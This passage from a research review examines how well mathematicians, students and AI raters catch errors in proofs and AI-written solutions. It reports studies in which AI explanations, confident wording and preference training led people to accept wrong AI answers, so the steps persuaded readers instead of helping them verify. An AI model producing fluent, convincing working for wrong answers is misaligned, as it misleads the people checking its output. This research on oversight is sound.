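The eye movements do not fit the description of mathematicians skimming a proof before reading it closely. On average, Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians first looked at the last line after half of their reading time, and students after about two thirds. A reader who skimmed first would have reached it much sooner. The result was nearly identical for the sound proof, whose two cases give it a structure worth looking over in advance. One mathematician said afterwards that she normally scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed otherwise.

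The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A reader can learn something about a proof's structure without looking ahead, since the opening words "Suppose to the contrary" identify a proof by contradiction. Weber observed mathematicians checking structure, but the claim that they skim the whole proof came from their own accounts. Inglis and Alcock suggest that those accounts may be wrong, or may describe how mathematicians read to understand a proof, not to judge it. The arguments in Inglis and Alcock's study also fit on one screen, so mathematicians may still skim a 30-page paper. Whether they skim matters for long derivations because a line-by-line reading can miss an omitted case.

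### Disagreement among experts

When mathematicians disagree about a proof, they may have noticed different errors or applied different standards. The remaining argument in the eye-movement study derives the integral of 1/x from the formula for other powers of x by letting the power approach −1. Six mathematicians accepted it and six rejected it. One suspected that the argument would work, but objected that it was unclear which definitions of the logarithm and the exponential function it used.

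Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted the argument kept their verdict after the researchers showed them a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, which suggests that they had not simply overlooked a problem.

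Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto argued in *Mathematical proof* (2016) that the data do not support such a striking conclusion. People can disagree about how to apply a standard they share, especially when nobody has told them what the argument may take for granted.

Whether people accept an argument with a gap can depend on who wrote it. All eight of Weber's participants knew the theorem about primes that fills the gap, but they hesitated because they didn't know whether students on the course were allowed to use it. One said he would accept the argument from the interviewer but could not decide whether to accept it from a student.

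Mathematicians agree more about typical proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but strongly agreed that typical proofs were valid. Those who disagreed also knew that many colleagues would not share their view.

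Such agreement doesn't always show whether people can find errors. For a similar survey in *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice*, Weber (2015) told 108 mathematicians to assume that every statement was true and every calculation correct, so they judged only the type of reasoning. He also asked them to imagine a respected colleague saying that someone had proved a conjecture in their field. On average, they gave an 81% chance that reading the proof would make them certain of the result, and a 78% chance that they could fill in every gap.

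Clear errors are better than gaps for measuring how well people check AI derivations, because experts disagree about gaps, including when they grade AI proofs.

### Planted errors in manuscripts and spreadsheets

People find a much smaller share of errors when they review a whole scientific paper. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the medical journal BMJ had accepted, introduced weaknesses in eight areas, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who returned a review commented on an average of two. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers reported an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second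 and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%, and training made little difference.

These figures can't be used as detection rates for derivations. Many of the errors concerned the design of a medical study, such as how patients were assigned to treatments. Reviewers also advise an editor on whether to publish, so after finding one serious flaw they have little reason to list the others. The studies counted only the errors that reviewers reported, and reviewers may have noticed more.

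Spreadsheets are closer to derivations, because each cell can depend on earlier ones and a wrong formula can cause errors in every cell that relies on it. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko asked 60 students to search a spreadsheet for planted errors. Students working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. If three people each missed 37% of errors independently, together they would find 95%. The lower actual figure suggests that people tend to miss the same errors, the problem of shared blind spots described earlier.

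### Errors that remain in mathematics papers

Planted errors can't show how many mistakes survive normal checking by authors and their colleagues. AI models have recently made it practical to search large numbers of papers for such mistakes. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes one search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about AI and mathematics. He and his colleagues had the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers without peer review, and search for counterexamples.

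A counterexample to a theorem is a case in which all the theorem's conditions hold but its conclusion is false. The search covered 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 and another 137 from August and September 2026.

| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
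| Edge: the meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |

Counterexamples are relatively easy to confirm. If someone says a theorem fails for n = 2, a reader can work through that case without following the whole proof. Gehrunger reports that every counterexample was verified and rated for severity, but doesn't say who did this. The severity ratings involve judgment, since one reader may see a missing condition as a simple repair and another may see it as a serious error.

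The search also looked only for false theorems. A theorem can be true even though its published proof is wrong, as with the gap argument, and a true theorem has no counterexample. The search did not cover errors in supporting results, and the model may have missed some counterexamples. If the confirmed findings are correct, the share of these papers with a serious error somewhere is therefore probably higher than 6%.

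That share is closer to a base rate of errors and does not measure how often readers miss them. To calculate a miss rate, we would need to know how many errors the authors and their colleagues had already found and fixed. Some of the papers may also have had no careful reader except their authors.

The rate fell to 1.5% in the later papers, which is two papers out of 137. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because some authors had already checked their drafts with AI and fixed what it found. He also raises the possibility that AI models have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped to write.

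Peer-reviewed papers also contain mistakes. Castillo-Ramirez (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. Some of the mistakes were theorems that have counterexamples. Another was in his own 2023 paper, where a proof misdescribed part of a construction, although the theorem still seems to be true. His co-author had noticed the mistake without AI a few months earlier, but only after publication.

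This small test measured how often the AI's objections were right, not how many errors it missed. Castillo-Ramirez points out that he could confirm a specific objection in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Specific objections are similarly quick to check in AI debate, but that doesn't help anyone certify a paper in which the AI finds no errors.

### Differences between human and AI authors

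People who are confused often write confusingly. The muddled argument uses one symbol for two different numbers and splits into cases that have nothing to do with multiples of 3, so a reader has reason to be suspicious before finding the fatal error. An AI model can make a similar error in orderly, conventional prose without these warning signs, as in the research-level proofs described earlier as "fluently wrong".

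The student data give only mixed support for the idea that tidy writing makes errors harder to find. Inglis and Alcock's students caught the error in the muddled argument 9 times out of 18, compared with 7 for the neater reversed argument. But they caught the error 14 times in the gap argument, which is as neat as the reversed one. The arguments also differ in their type of error, so a fair test would have to present the same error in both tidy and muddled writing.

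Readers also use what they know about the author. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they were more likely to assume a doubtful step was wrong if a student had written it. One said he would look deeper into a strange step if a mathematician had written it, but usually assumed a student's strange step was nonsense. Another tended to believe published proofs in fields he didn't know. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged the same arguments differently depending on whether they believed a student or a fellow mathematician had written them.

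An AI model may prove a difficult lemma and then make an elementary mistake on the next page, so neither the trust readers give a respected colleague nor the suspicion they give a struggling student suits its work. Trusting readers may supply a justification for a step that has none, and suspicious readers may reject a sound step because it is unfamiliar.

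## Experiments with errors planted in AI solutions

Two recent experiments give the most direct evidence on how well people find errors planted in AI solutions. In both, students read short solutions to easy problems, and the researchers varied the format of the steps. In one experiment, added structure helped students find the errors, while in the other, some kinds of structure seemed to make errors harder to find.

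### School problems with nine kinds of error

Zhou and colleagues tested 125 undergraduates from two American universities who had all taken mathematics beyond high school. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that researchers use to test AI models. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet.

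The flawed solutions came from earlier work by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They had the AI model GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that one step contained one error of a chosen kind. In the bathroom problem, the nine kinds could look like this:

| Kind of error | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Calculation | 5 × 10 = 45 |
| Counting | Counting the tiles across the width one by one and stopping at 9 |
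| Wrong value from the problem | 8-inch tiles instead of 6-inch ones |
| Invented fact | A bathtub covers 12 square feet of the floor |
| Unit conversion | 60 inches = 6 feet |
| Wrong operator | 5 + 10 instead of 5 × 10 |
| Wrong formula | 2 × (5 + 10), which gives the perimeter |
| Missing step | Multiplying 5 feet by 120, without converting the length to feet |
| Contradiction | A width of 5 feet that later becomes 6 |

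Three evaluators checked a sample of 180 rewritten solutions and found that 92.5% matched the specification exactly. A few of the solutions students read may therefore have contained a different error from the one recorded.

Each participant read ten solutions of four to seven steps, with no time limit. They judged each solution correct or incorrect, and if they thought it was incorrect, they typed in the step where it went wrong. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays:

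- Plain text: the problem, the steps in ordinary prose, and the answer.
- Stepped text: the same steps one at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back.
- Code: a line of simplified program code for each step, such as "width_feet = width_inches / 12".
- Graph: a box for each quantity, with arrows for the operations that connect them. An arrow marked "÷ 12" leads from "60 in" to "5 ft".

The last three displays also placed the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

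| Display | Correct verdicts | Wrong step correctly named | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays beat plain text by a statistically significant margin on both verdicts and localization. The verdicts did not differ significantly among the three, so the graph's lead over the other two may be due to chance. No two displays differed significantly in time. The statistics also contain a mistake, because the same test result, H(3) = 13.12, appears for verdicts, localization and time, and three different sets of measurements would hardly ever give the same value. The conclusions above rest on the separate figures for comparisons between pairs of displays.

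Zhou and colleagues also compared the displays separately for each kind of error and found no significant difference for any of the nine. They took this, along with generally higher scores for the interactive displays, as a sign that the benefit holds across kinds of error. But only about 31 people used each display, and each person saw each kind of error once. If the graph raised accuracy on unit conversions from 73.5% to 85.6%, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 percentage points, so a test would usually miss the improvement. The displays may help with all nine kinds of error or only with a few.

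### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

The pool held 450 wrong solutions and 50 sound ones, and each participant's ten included only one sound solution. The percentages therefore limit the detection rate to a fairly narrow range. Readers of plain text must have caught between 71% of the errors, if they all accepted the sound solution, and 82%, if they all rejected it. For readers of the graph, the range is 84% to 95%. These two ranges don't overlap, so readers of the graph caught more errors than readers of plain text, however either group judged the sound solution. The ranges for stepped text (78% to 90%) and code (81% to 92%) overlap with the range for plain text.

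The higher detection rate could still come from greater suspicion rather than better judgment. Under the standard model of signal detection, the two readers compared earlier, with detection rates of 70% and 90% and false alarm rates of 10% and 30%, differ only in how readily they object. If nine out of ten solutions were wrong, the first reader would average 72% correct verdicts and the second 88%. That gap is larger than the one between plain text and the graph, so greater suspicion alone could explain the whole improvement.

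The localization results make guessing an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out that graphs make readers more suspicious. Someone who half notices an odd step might report it in a graph but not in plain text, and would then name the right step.

Including more error-free solutions would have settled the matter by showing how often each display caused false alarms. Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test would have required 18 solutions per person, which they feared would tire people out. They could have kept the test at ten solutions by giving each person five error-free ones and five with different kinds of error, varying which of the nine kinds each person saw.

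The high share of wrong solutions probably also raised detection rates across all four displays. After finding mistakes in the first four or five solutions, a participant has good reason to expect one in the next. In visual search, people are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. If readers are similarly reluctant to report rare errors, these students would miss more of them in ordinary use, where AI models get most problems of this kind right.

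### Highlights that made readers less suspicious

A display can also make people too trusting. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) asked 63 students to judge AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers were wrong, with errors the AI models had made themselves. Some students saw key facts highlighted in matching colours in the question and the solution, while the others saw the same solutions without highlights. Students had up to two minutes for each answer.

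With highlights, students' average time fell from 62 seconds to 47. Their false alarm rate fell from 21% to 16%, but their detection rate also fell, from 72% to 55%, so balanced accuracy dropped from 76% to 70%. The fall in detection is probably not due to chance, though the change in false alarms could easily be, because participants varied a great deal.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because AI models are right more often than wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, the rates in their experiment imply that readers would judge 82% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. But 5.6% of the answers they approved with highlights would be wrong, compared with 3.8% without. A person who plans to rely on the approved answers is better off without highlights.

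### Six ways of writing the solution

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested 50 people whom they recruited in university courses. They gave the AI model GPT-5 the same problems with six different methods of prompting, which produced solutions in six formats:

- Direct answer: the model receives only the question.
- Plain step-by-step text: the prompt adds "let's think step by step".
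- Repeated solutions: the model solves the problem several times, and the most common answer wins.
- Plan first: the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- Sub-questions: the model splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order.
- Template: the model finds a general method for that type of problem and applies it.

The problems covered school arithmetic, logic puzzles and similar exercises, and factual questions that required combining several pieces of information. Lim and colleagues kept only the problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140. Solutions to those 27 averaged about four steps. For the error test, they chose nine problems and planted a miscalculation or a false premise in some of the solutions.

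Each participant judged all six versions of one problem, some sound and some flawed, in random order. For each version, they could answer that there was no error, name a step as wrong, or say they could not tell. Of the 400 judgments, 173 (43%) were of flawed solutions, so participants had less reason to expect an error each time than those in Zhou and colleagues' study.

| Format | Flawed solutions noticed | Right step, if the reader named one | Right step, out of all flawed solutions | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
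|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95%) | 88% | 2 of 26 (8%) | 11 |
| Sub-questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 73% | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
| Repeated solutions | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 65% | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 58% | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 |
| Plan first | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57%) | 50% | 5 of 26 (19%) | 13 |
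| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 44% | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

Participants noticed between 92% and 96% of flawed solutions in every format. Rates elsewhere would probably be lower, because Lim and colleagues counted "cannot determine" as noticing, and every participant read several solutions to the same problem. Anyone who had already read a correct solution could use it as a reference when checking the next one.

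Readers' ability to locate the error varied far more between formats. With plain step-by-step text, nearly everyone who named a step named the right one, but with plans and templates, only a little over half did. In the template format, readers recognized 96% of the flawed solutions as flawed and located the error in 44%.

The differences in false alarms are much less certain. The lowest rate, 7.7%, comes from two false alarms among 26 sound solutions, and the highest, 20.8%, from five among 24. Even if the two formats were equally prone to false alarms, plain text would have a rate lower by at least this much about 18% of the time. Answering "Cannot determine" for a sound solution also counted as a false alarm, so some of these readers may have been confused without believing they had found a mistake.

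Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that don't serve them best. Plan-first solutions received the most votes for overall usefulness, although readers located only half of the errors in them. But they led plain text by only 13 votes to 11. Readers were best at locating errors in plain text, and it also got the most votes, 16 out of 50, as the format in which errors were easiest to detect. The preference for structure is clearer in the combined vote for plans, sub-questions and templates, which was 31.

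Other studies also suggest that people's ratings are a poor substitute for testing them. In *ReTrace* (2025), 18 people read the long working of an AI reasoning model as plain text and in two interactive displays. Seventeen of them preferred one of the displays, and people summarized the model's strategy better when using the displays. They judged the final answer correctly 17 times out of 18 with plain text, and 16 and 17 times with the two displays, but the questions were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that people rated solutions as more useful and easier to use when an AI model wrote them as self-contained, labelled steps. A better rating could mean that errors stand out more, or just that the solution is more pleasant to read. The graph in Zhou and colleagues'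 study had the best error detection and also, according to their project page, 91% satisfaction.

### Why the two results differ

Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in different ways, including with graphs and buttons, while Lim and colleagues had the AI model write different steps, including with plans and templates. The only format they both tested was plain step-by-step text, so both results could be right.

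The kind of structure may explain the results. In a graph, each arrow shows which quantities a step depends on, so the reader can check one operation at a time. A plan or template adds a general description of the method before the numbers appear. If a false premise appears in the plan and again when the model carries it out, the reader has to decide which of the two steps to count as the error. Sub-questions divide up the work without describing it twice, and readers located most of the errors in that format. Nobody has tested this explanation. Simplicity alone doesn't explain the results, because readers did poorly with direct answers too.

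Interactivity may matter less than it seems. Zhou and colleagues changed several features at once, so they can't tell whether the buttons, the layout, the colours or the summary made the difference. The code display did about as well as stepped text, even though it didn't reveal the solution one step at a time. Colour is unlikely to be the main reason, since highlights lowered detection in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The summary could help without any interaction, because a reader can spot a wrong value by comparing the summary's numbers with those in the solution.

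The small number of problems weakens Lim and colleagues' study more than the number of readers does. If readers were equally likely to locate errors in plain text and in plan-first solutions, a gap as large as 21 out of 22 against 12 out of 21 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But this calculation accounts only for differences between readers. Four of the formats, including these two, had errors in only six solutions each, with about four readers per solution. If the error was hard to locate in two of the six, readers could locate a third fewer errors for reasons unrelated to the format. Zhou and colleagues drew on 450 flawed solutions and collected about 280 judgments of them per display, so a few unusual problems would affect their results much less.

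Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts also changed the length, wording and level of detail of the solutions. They planted errors in the factual questions only for the sub-question and template formats. The scores for those two formats therefore partly reflect a different task. This makes the evidence that a good display helps people find errors in short arithmetic stronger than the evidence that plans and templates hurt.

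### Readers who saw only one solution

Participants in all these experiments judged several solutions, and could become more or less suspicious along the way. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by giving each of 800 people a single piece of AI reasoning, about moral judgment rather than mathematics. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a situation, read an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

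When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of readers reported an error. Readers caught 69% of planted contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, in which the researchers had removed an important premise or step. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models and found that omissions were the most common fault.

An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction because it doesn't give the reader two conflicting statements to compare. Missing cases and unstated reasons in proofs are hard to notice for the same reason. But the 39% figure may not apply to mathematics. Some readers may have noticed the missing premise and thought it too obvious to mention, which is more reasonable in a moral argument than in a proof.

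People also objected less often when the wording was confident. Park and colleagues varied only the tone, for example by replacing "it seems" with "it is evident that". Readers reported an error in 50% of cases with hedged wording, 47% with neutral wording and 41% with confident wording. These averages must include cases with sound reasoning, because the detection rates for the three kinds of planted error alone average 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to object without making them worse at noticing errors. Readers who missed a planted error trusted the AI model about as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

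### Easy problems and forewarned readers

Zhou and colleagues' participants spent about a minute on each GSM8K problem, which is often long enough for an undergraduate to solve it. They could work out the answer, see that the AI model's was different, and look for the reason. A reader of a research proof, or a student using AI on a problem beyond their ability, can't do this. Even with this advantage, participants who read plain text missed 18% to 29% of the errors. They were volunteers with nothing at stake, so they may have missed some because they didn't try hard.

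The researchers also told everyone to judge whether the solution was correct. Experiments that do this can't measure how many errors people miss in ordinary use by not checking at all. Of the nine experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed, eight said they reviewed an AI model's reasoning sometimes or often, but people who rarely do so were unlikely to be in that sample.

The effect of planting errors is harder to judge. Readers of plain text detected 72% of the AI models' own errors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, within the 71% to 82% range for planted errors in Zhou and colleagues' study. This similarity is only weak evidence that planted errors are a fair substitute for natural ones in simple problems, because the studies differed in their questions, time limits and share of wrong answers. It also provides little evidence about harder work, where natural errors include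 unjustified assumptions that a list of nine arithmetic mistakes doesn't cover.

The solutions with planted errors were all short. Those in Zhou and colleagues' study had at most seven steps, and those in Lim and colleagues' averaged about four. Extending the results to longer derivations would require error rates per step, and small uncertainties in those rates grow quickly over many steps. If readers wrongly doubt 7.7% of sound four-step solutions, they wrongly doubt about 2% of sound steps. At that rate, they would wrongly doubt at least one step in 63% of sound 50-step derivations. If the true rate for four-step solutions were 20.8%, they would do so in 95%. The 7.7% and 20.8% rates each come from about 25 judgments.

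## Experiments comparing judgments with and without the steps

Everyone in the planted-error experiments saw some working. Even the direct answers in Lim and colleagues' study contained separate statements that readers could identify as wrong. To test whether steps improve judgment at all, researchers have to show some people only the AI model's answer and others the same answer with its steps, and it isn't obvious which group should do better.

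The argument for showing steps is that they let a reader verify an answer instead of trusting it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI model's explanation improves a person's decisions only if it makes the answer easier to verify. In the paper's example, a person told only that there is a way through a maze has to trust the model or solve the maze, but if the model also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall.

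Mathematics should suit this kind of checking better than almost any other subject. Fok and Weld cite psychological research from the 1980s which found that groups solving mathematical problems and puzzles needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it to the others. Demonstration works when everyone accepts the same rules and the listeners know enough to recognize a correct solution. Readers of AI derivations usually accept the rules but may lack the knowledge.

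The argument against showing the steps is that they can make a wrong answer more convincing. An AI model can produce orderly, competent-looking working as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Readers who take the working as a sign of quality without checking it will accept more answers, both right and wrong.

If seeing the steps helps readers verify, the detection rate should rise and the false alarm rate should fall. If the steps persuade readers, both rates should fall, because readers will object less often whether or not there is an error.

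Earlier experiments with AI advice had mixed results. As Fok and Weld summarize them, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that drawn paths helped people with mazes enough that a person and an AI model together did better than either alone. Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people logic questions and reviews to classify as positive or negative. Explanations helped no more than showing the AI model's answer with a confidence score, and made people agree with the model more often whether or not it was right.

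Fok and Weld attribute the conflicting results to whether an explanation lets people verify the AI's answer. They list 29 tasks from earlier studies, including five where explanations clearly made the person and the AI better together than either was alone. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in those five tasks and in none of the other 24. However, they made these judgments themselves, already knowing the results, and none of the tasks involved checking proofs or worked solutions.

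### Competition problems with and without the solution

Zhu and colleagues directly compared how people judge AI answers with and without the derivation. They used 40 problems at the level of American high-school mathematics contests, and half of the AI answers were right. The 19 participants were undergraduates who had passed a screening test in which they judged six AI solutions and named the wrong steps. Each student judged eight answers without the steps and eight with the full solution, alternating between the two, and never saw the same problem twice. They had up to four minutes per problem, could not use paper or a calculator, and earned more for more accurate judgments.

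The students were right 83.6% of the time (127 of 152 judgments) when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time (123 of 152) when they also saw the solution. If we treat the judgments as independent, the standard error of this 2.7-point difference is about 4.4 points. A difference at least this large would then appear by chance more than half the time, even if seeing the solutions had no effect.

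The data are compatible with showing solutions lowering accuracy by up to about 11 percentage points or raising it by up to about 6. Reliably detecting a true difference of 5 points would take around 900 judgments in each condition.

We also can't tell from this result whether the solutions persuaded the students, because Zhu and colleagues report only the students' overall accuracy. If the solutions had lowered the detection rate by 15 points and the false alarm rate by 10, accuracy would have fallen by only 2.5 points, close to the change they observed. The students rated their confidence after every verdict, but the paper doesn't include those ratings, which could have shown whether the solutions made the students more confident without making them more accurate.

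These students, like Zhou and colleagues' participants, could often judge the answer without help. People who can't do this could gain more from the steps but are less able to check them.

The task also differs from checking a derivation because the students judged the final answer, not the steps. A student who rejected a right answer because of a real error in the steps would have been marked wrong. Fok and Weld describe a similar problem with mazes, where a drawn path that crosses a wall is a bad explanation but doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

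AI models judged the same 40 problems. When they had to reply immediately, their average accuracy rose from 55.0% with the answer alone to 84.8% with the solution. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that solutions help most when a reader would otherwise do badly. That is plausible, but their choice of problems exaggerates the gain. They picked half of them because AI judges got them wrong from the answer alone, so the judges were bound to do poorly without the solutions. When the AI judges could reason before replying, the gain was smaller, from 85.0% to 90.8%.

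### A score for how checkable the steps are

Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure called balanced verifiability. A rater, either a person or an AI model, first judges each answer without seeing its steps. This sorts the answers into four cells.

| | Rater accepts the answer alone | Rater rejects the answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | The steps should not raise false doubts | The steps should remove the doubt |
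| Answer is wrong | The steps should expose the error | The steps should not talk the rater round |

A rater then judges the answers with their steps. The score is the average of the four shares of correct verdicts:

balanced verifiability = (A + B + C + D) / 4

A and B are the shares of right answers that the rater judged correctly after seeing the steps, A for answers the rater had first accepted and B for those first rejected. C and D are the same shares for wrong answers. A rater who accepts everything scores 1 on A and B and 0 on C and D, for an average of 0.5. A rater who ignores the steps and repeats every earlier verdict also averages 0.5.

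The score still doesn't isolate what the steps contribute, because a high score can reflect a skilled rater as well as clear steps. Suppose a student never reads the steps, solves each problem afresh both times, and judges 80% of answers correctly, with unrelated errors on the two attempts. This student is right 80% of the time on the second attempt in every cell, so the score is 0.8.

Zhu and colleagues used this measure to compare AI models, with three other AI models as raters instead of people. The AI raters could reason briefly before judging an answer alone, but had to judge immediately when they saw the steps. The researchers chose this arrangement because it matched the students' judgments best. Agreement with the students, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for answers alone and 0.50 for answers with steps.

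Much of that agreement arises because both groups were usually right. If the students and AI raters had made their mistakes independently, with the same accuracy on right and wrong answers, kappa would have been about 0.47 and 0.43. So there is little evidence that AI raters miss the same errors as people, which matters most if they are to substitute for people.

### More accurate models and their wrong answers

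The next table shows the results for seven AI models on MATH500, the collection of competition problems from which the human study also drew its problems. The last two columns show the averages of the two cells for wrong answers and the two for right answers, respectively.

| Model | Answers right | Balanced verifiability | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
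| OLMo2-7B | 32.9% | 0.765 | 81% | 72% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.5% | 0.764 | 71% | 82% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 48.8% | 0.782 | 74% | 83% |
| Grok-4 | 78.7% | 0.765 | 62% | 91% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 90.3% | 0.833 | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen3 | 98.0% | 0.516 | 9% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 0.567 | 15% | 98% |

The two most accurate models had the lowest scores. Raters accepted nearly all of their right answers but also most of their wrong ones, which accounted for the entire loss. Llama4-Maverick is an exception, with 90.3% accuracy and the highest score. On GSM8K, the school word problems, all four of the more accurate models scored lower than the three weaker ones. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because the Qwen3 version tested is about as small as the three weakest models.

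Raters may find a better model's errors harder to catch because the questions it gets wrong are harder, not because its solutions are more deceptive. Zhu and colleagues used 200 questions from each collection, so a model that is right 98% of the time gets only about four of them wrong. These are likely to be the hardest questions, where any rater would struggle. A weaker model also gets easy questions wrong, and those errors are easier to catch. To separate the effect of the writing from the difficulty of the question, raters would have to judge wrong solutions to the same problems from both kinds of model.

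The scores also vary between comparisons. Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K scores 0.839 in one, 0.788 in another and 0.757 in a third. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which is larger than many of the differences they interpret.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training. A model learns first from a large body of text, then from example answers, and then from preference data, which trains it towards the kind of answer that people or other AI models prefer. According to their figures, verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the first and last stages for both models on all four question sets, although they describe it as stagnant during training.

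For both models, on all four sets, preference training made raters less likely to reject wrong answers that they had rejected without the steps, and more likely to accept right answers that they had doubted. For Tulu3.1-8B on MATH500, the share of these wrong answers that raters rejected fell from 90% to 85%, and the share of these right answers that they accepted rose from 63% to 75%.

We would expect this result if steps persuade raters. But the same training raised that model's accuracy on MATH500 from 31% to 45%, so raters judged a different set of wrong answers after training than before. Experiments that train models against human judges test the effect of training more directly.

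### Explanations of factual answers

Experiments with factual questions have involved many more people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. People saw an AI answer to each question, and half of the answers were right. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, and some came with links to sources.

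Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people judge whether claims were true. One group of 16 saw only the claim, and another 16 people also saw an explanation from an early version of ChatGPT, which included its verdict. The table leaves out Kim and colleagues' answers with links.

| Study | What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
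|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | AI answer alone | 67% | 22% |
| Kim and colleagues | AI answer with explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Si and colleagues | Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Si and colleagues | Claim with AI verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |

In both studies, people who saw explanations did better when the AI model was right and worse when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues' study better isolates the effect of the explanations, because both groups knew the AI's answer. Si and colleagues showed the verdict and explanation together. People might have followed a verdict of "true" or "false" alone nearly as often, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the explanation.

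In Kim and colleagues' experiment, balanced accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree with an answer. Agreement rose by less than 5 points for wrong answers, which could also be due to chance, and by 11 points for right answers, which probably was not. Both accuracy scores are below 50% because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

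Explanations also raised people's confidence in their own final answers. On a seven-point scale, it rose from 4.6 to 5.3 when the AI was right and from 4.9 to 5.5 when it was wrong. People rated how well the AI had justified its answer almost the same for right answers (5.52) and wrong ones (5.51), which suggests they couldn't tell good justifications from bad ones.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves by giving facts or figures that disproved the answer. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil at just under half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, so part of the gap may come from the questions themselves.

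Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT and think aloud, and this smaller study did include calculations. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each square held double the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, so checking the doubling would not have revealed the mistake. The participant first accepted the answer and found the mistake only after looking at outside sources.

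### More words and more confidence

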